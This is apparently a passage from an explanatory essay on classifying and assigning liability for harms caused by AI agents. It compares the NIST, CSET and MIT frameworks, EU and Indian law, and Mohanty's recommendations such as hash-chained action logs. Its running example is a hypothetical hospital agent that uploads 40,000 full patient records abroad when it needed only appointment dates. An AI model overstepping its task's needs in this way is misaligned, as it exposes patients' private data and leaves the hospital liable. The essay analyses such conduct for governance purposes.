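Mohanty's map is one of several ways to classify harm from AI, and one example shows how they differ. Suppose a private hospital asks an agent to analyse its waiting times. The agent needs only appointment dates, but it uploads the full records of 40,000 patients to an analysis service abroad. Nobody has attacked the hospital, and the agent has permission to use both the records and the service.

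| Classification | Where the leak would go |
|---|---|
| Five-level map | Individual: privacy. Organisational: security exposure and reputation. National: data sovereignty |
| NIST framework | Harm to people, including groups, and harm to an organisation |
| CSET framework | An intangible harm to patients that has already happened and is linked to an AI system's behaviour |
| MIT repository | Cause: an AI system, unintentionally, after deployment. Domain: loss of privacy |

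NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary guidance from the US government's standards agency. It divides harms into harm to people, to organisations and to ecosystems. *Framing AI risks* reproduces the list, in which harm to people includes discrimination against a group, and ecosystems include supply chains, the global financial system and the natural environment.

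In the hospital case, this would remind an assessor that the leak could be much worse for patients with HIV, who might face discrimination as a group. The five-level map has no row for them. But NIST has no category for a state, so an assessor might not notice that the country had lost control of its citizens' medical data.

NIST's categories may also change for political reasons. NIST is revising the framework, and the White House told it in a July 2025 plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

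*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, sets out a framework that requires four things: an entity, a harm the entity has suffered or might suffer, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. The framework separates harm that has occurred from harm that might occur. The patients have already lost their privacy, while identity theft is still a possibility. The required link would probably exclude the theft of Drift's tokens, since Drift's AI did nothing to cause it. An assessor could list the state as a harmed entity, but the framework, unlike the map, would not prompt her to.

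Saeri and colleagues adapted their severity scale partly from CSET's work. On their scale, a leak of identifiable data about up to 1,000 people is "minor", one affecting up to a million is "substantial", and a larger one is at least "severe". The hospital leak would be substantial. A scale like this shows the assessor how large a harm is, which the map does not, but it also puts the leak on the same level as an accident with 1 to 99 casualties.

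The classification of causes in MIT's *The AI risk repository* is the most useful for preventing another leak. The repository's "other" category, for risks that arise from people and AI together, might fit this case better because the hospital gave the agent far more access than it needed. But the repository doesn't record who suffers or how badly. Its privacy category also covers the loss of confidential intellectual property, so the patients' diagnoses and the hospital's unpublished research could both fall under it.

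Other risk frameworks also have gaps. Those in the MIT repository cover an average of eight of its 24 kinds of risk, and none covers more than 20. Of these four, only the map would specifically prompt the hospital to think about data sovereignty, though it wouldn't help decide who should compensate the patients.

### Who should pay when an agent does harm?

Mohanty describes liability as the most contested issue in governing agents. The developers he interviewed want responsibility to be "closest to where the agentic action is being performed", which usually means the deployer. They say they have little information about how customers use their models, and that contracts often forbid them from looking. In the hospital case, the developer could reasonably say it did not choose which records the agent could open.

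Deployers reply that developers have more power because they design a model's guardrails and decide how customers may use it. They argue that responsibility should therefore not depend only on who knows what the agent is doing. The hospital could say that it couldn't retrain the model to leave out diagnoses it didn't need.

The leak experiments suggest that both are partly right, because how often an agent disclosed private data depended on its model and on the software around it.

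One expert in the Delphi study argued for holding users responsible by comparing AI to a knife. If manufacturers were more responsible for knife crime than the people who commit it, the expert said, they would eventually sell only blunt knives. This is a good argument about deliberate misuse, but it doesn't cover accidents like the hospital leak.

A common principle in the economics of law is that people should pay for harm they could have prevented cheaply. With agents, this can apply to both the company that uses the agent and the one that developed it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hospital has a 2 per cent chance each year of a leak that would cost €5 million, an expected loss of €100,000. By spending €20,000 a year on tighter access, the hospital can halve the risk and cut its expected loss by €50,000. The developer can halve the remaining risk by spending €10 million a year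 on a safer model. That saves each hospital another €25,000, or €25 million in total if 1,000 such hospitals use the model.

Both measures are worth taking. But if only hospitals pay for leaks, the developer has no direct financial reason to spend the €10 million, unless hospitals can tell which models are safer and switch to them. If only the developer pays, hospitals have less reason to limit access. It is therefore better to share liability than to always place it all on the same party.

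Customers need a simpler rule, because they should not have to work out which company was at fault. A Reserve Bank of India committee proposed one in August 2025. As Mohanty quotes it, regulated firms "must continue to remain liable for any loss suffered by customers". The committee also suggested that the supervisor be lenient when a firm with proper safeguards makes its first mistake, though the firm would still be liable to customers.

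Under this approach, which a committee has recommended but which is not law, a defrauded customer can go straight to the bank, and the bank can try to recover the money from its supplier. It works less well for a small bank, which may have to accept a large developer's standard contract, including its limits on compensation. It also doesn't help people who are not customers, such as someone whose identity a criminal used to open an account.

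### The law in the EU

The EU has two main routes to compensation, and they start with different companies. The 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people have to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and in very technical cases they can presume a defect.

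If an agent cancelled the wrong hospital appointment and the patient became seriously ill as a result, the patient might have a claim against the company that made the agent. The developer of the underlying model could also be liable if the model was a defective component. For injuries like this, the law roughly matches the experts' view that responsibility belongs with the companies that build AI.

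However, the directive does not cover a breach of privacy alone, and businesses cannot use it to claim for lost data. PocketOS, for example, could not have relied on it after it lost its database. A business would normally depend on its contracts and national law.

For the hospital leak, patients would claim under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles them to compensation, including for distress, from the organisation that decides why and how to use their data. That is the hospital, which avoids paying only if it proves that it was not responsible in any way. A developer that runs the model for the hospital would normally be a "processor", liable only if it broke the GDPR's specific duties for processors or the hospital's lawful instructions. If both are responsible, a patient can claim the full amount from either one, and the two can then divide the cost. This is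 a sensible rule for agents because the patient doesn't have to wait for the hospital and the developer to settle their shares of the blame.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove in other cases, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The AI Act imposes duties and fines but does not create a right to compensation. According to PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2027.

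The same timeline reports that a Munich court held Google liable that month for false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. The ruling suggests that a company cannot easily avoid liability by blaming its AI for what the company publishes. It does not show how to divide liability between developers and deployers, because Google is both.

### The law in India

India has no liability law specifically for AI. Until May 2027, patients can claim compensation under the Information Technology Act (2000) from a company whose negligent security caused them a loss. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act (2023) will then remove that provision. The 2023 act allows fines of up to ₹250 crore (₹2.5 billion) for inadequate security, which go to the government rather than to patients.

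The 2023 Act makes the hospital responsible for what its processors do on its behalf, whatever their contract says. This resembles the Reserve Bank committee's approach, except that the Act provides no payment to the patient. Patients may still be able to complain to a consumer commission about poor service, though there appears to be no Indian ruling on a leak by an agent. A fine could make the hospital more careful, but patients who lost their jobs after a diagnosis became public would need another way to get compensation.

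### What Mohanty recommends

Mohanty's six recommendations vary in how much they would help close the gap between the people exposed to harm and those responsible for preventing it.

| Recommendation | Who would mainly have to act | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Broader risk assessment, with voluntary incident reports | Developers, deployers and regulators | Indirect: shows who suffers |
| Voluntary commitments on basic safeguards | Leading developers and large deployers | Partial: asks the right companies to act, but without penalties |
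| Technical standards, with independent checks | AI safety institutes and standards bodies | Partial: makes promises easier to verify |
| Records of what agents do | Companies that build agents | Direct: helps to establish who caused a harm |
| More control for users | Companies that offer agents | Partial: helps users but not other people affected |
| International coordination | Governments | Partial: helps when harm crosses a border |

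The commitments would cover nine subjects, including security, human oversight and telling people when they are dealing with an agent. Mohanty considers them the most practical first step because the technology changes quickly and companies disagree about details. But a company can break a voluntary promise under competitive pressure, and one of the researchers he interviewed described the approach as "trust me bro". Independent audits, which Mohanty also recommends, would at least reveal broken promises.

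Better records would do the most to settle disputes about blame. Mohanty suggests a chain in which each step an agent takes produces a record linked to the one before. One common way to do this is to give each record a hash, a short code calculated from its contents and the previous code:

codeₙ = H(recordₙ, codeₙ₋₁)

If someone changes an early record, its code and the codes that follow no longer match. An investigator could use the chain to see that the hospital's agent opened 40,000 full patient records and then uploaded them. But the chain can't show whether a record was accurate or complete when the agent's software wrote it. It also doesn't establish whether the hospital should have allowed that access, or whether the developer should have trained the model to refuse. Detailed records of an agent's work could contain patients' private data, so the hospital would have to protect them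 too.

Mohanty's proposals for users include clear permission settings, access restricted by default, and the ability to see and delete what an agent remembers. These help someone with a personal agent, but the patients never used the hospital's agent and would have no settings to change. More settings can also shift work onto users, whom the experts considered much less responsible than developers. Mohanty recognises part of this problem, noting that people use agents to avoid making every small decision themselves.

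Mohanty calls for an urgent decision on liability, but none of the six recommendations specifies who should pay. This is the biggest omission, because records and standards give companies a much stronger reason to be careful if a court or regulator can use them. Saeri and colleagues suggest regulation, liability and mandatory insurance as ways to make companies bear more of the costs they impose on others.

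Insurance could pay the hospital's patients before anyone established whether the model or the access settings were at fault. Insurers could also charge less to hospitals that limit access or choose safer models, which would give developers a reason to compete on safety. But to set those prices, insurers would need failure rates, which they cannot calculate from public incident databases.
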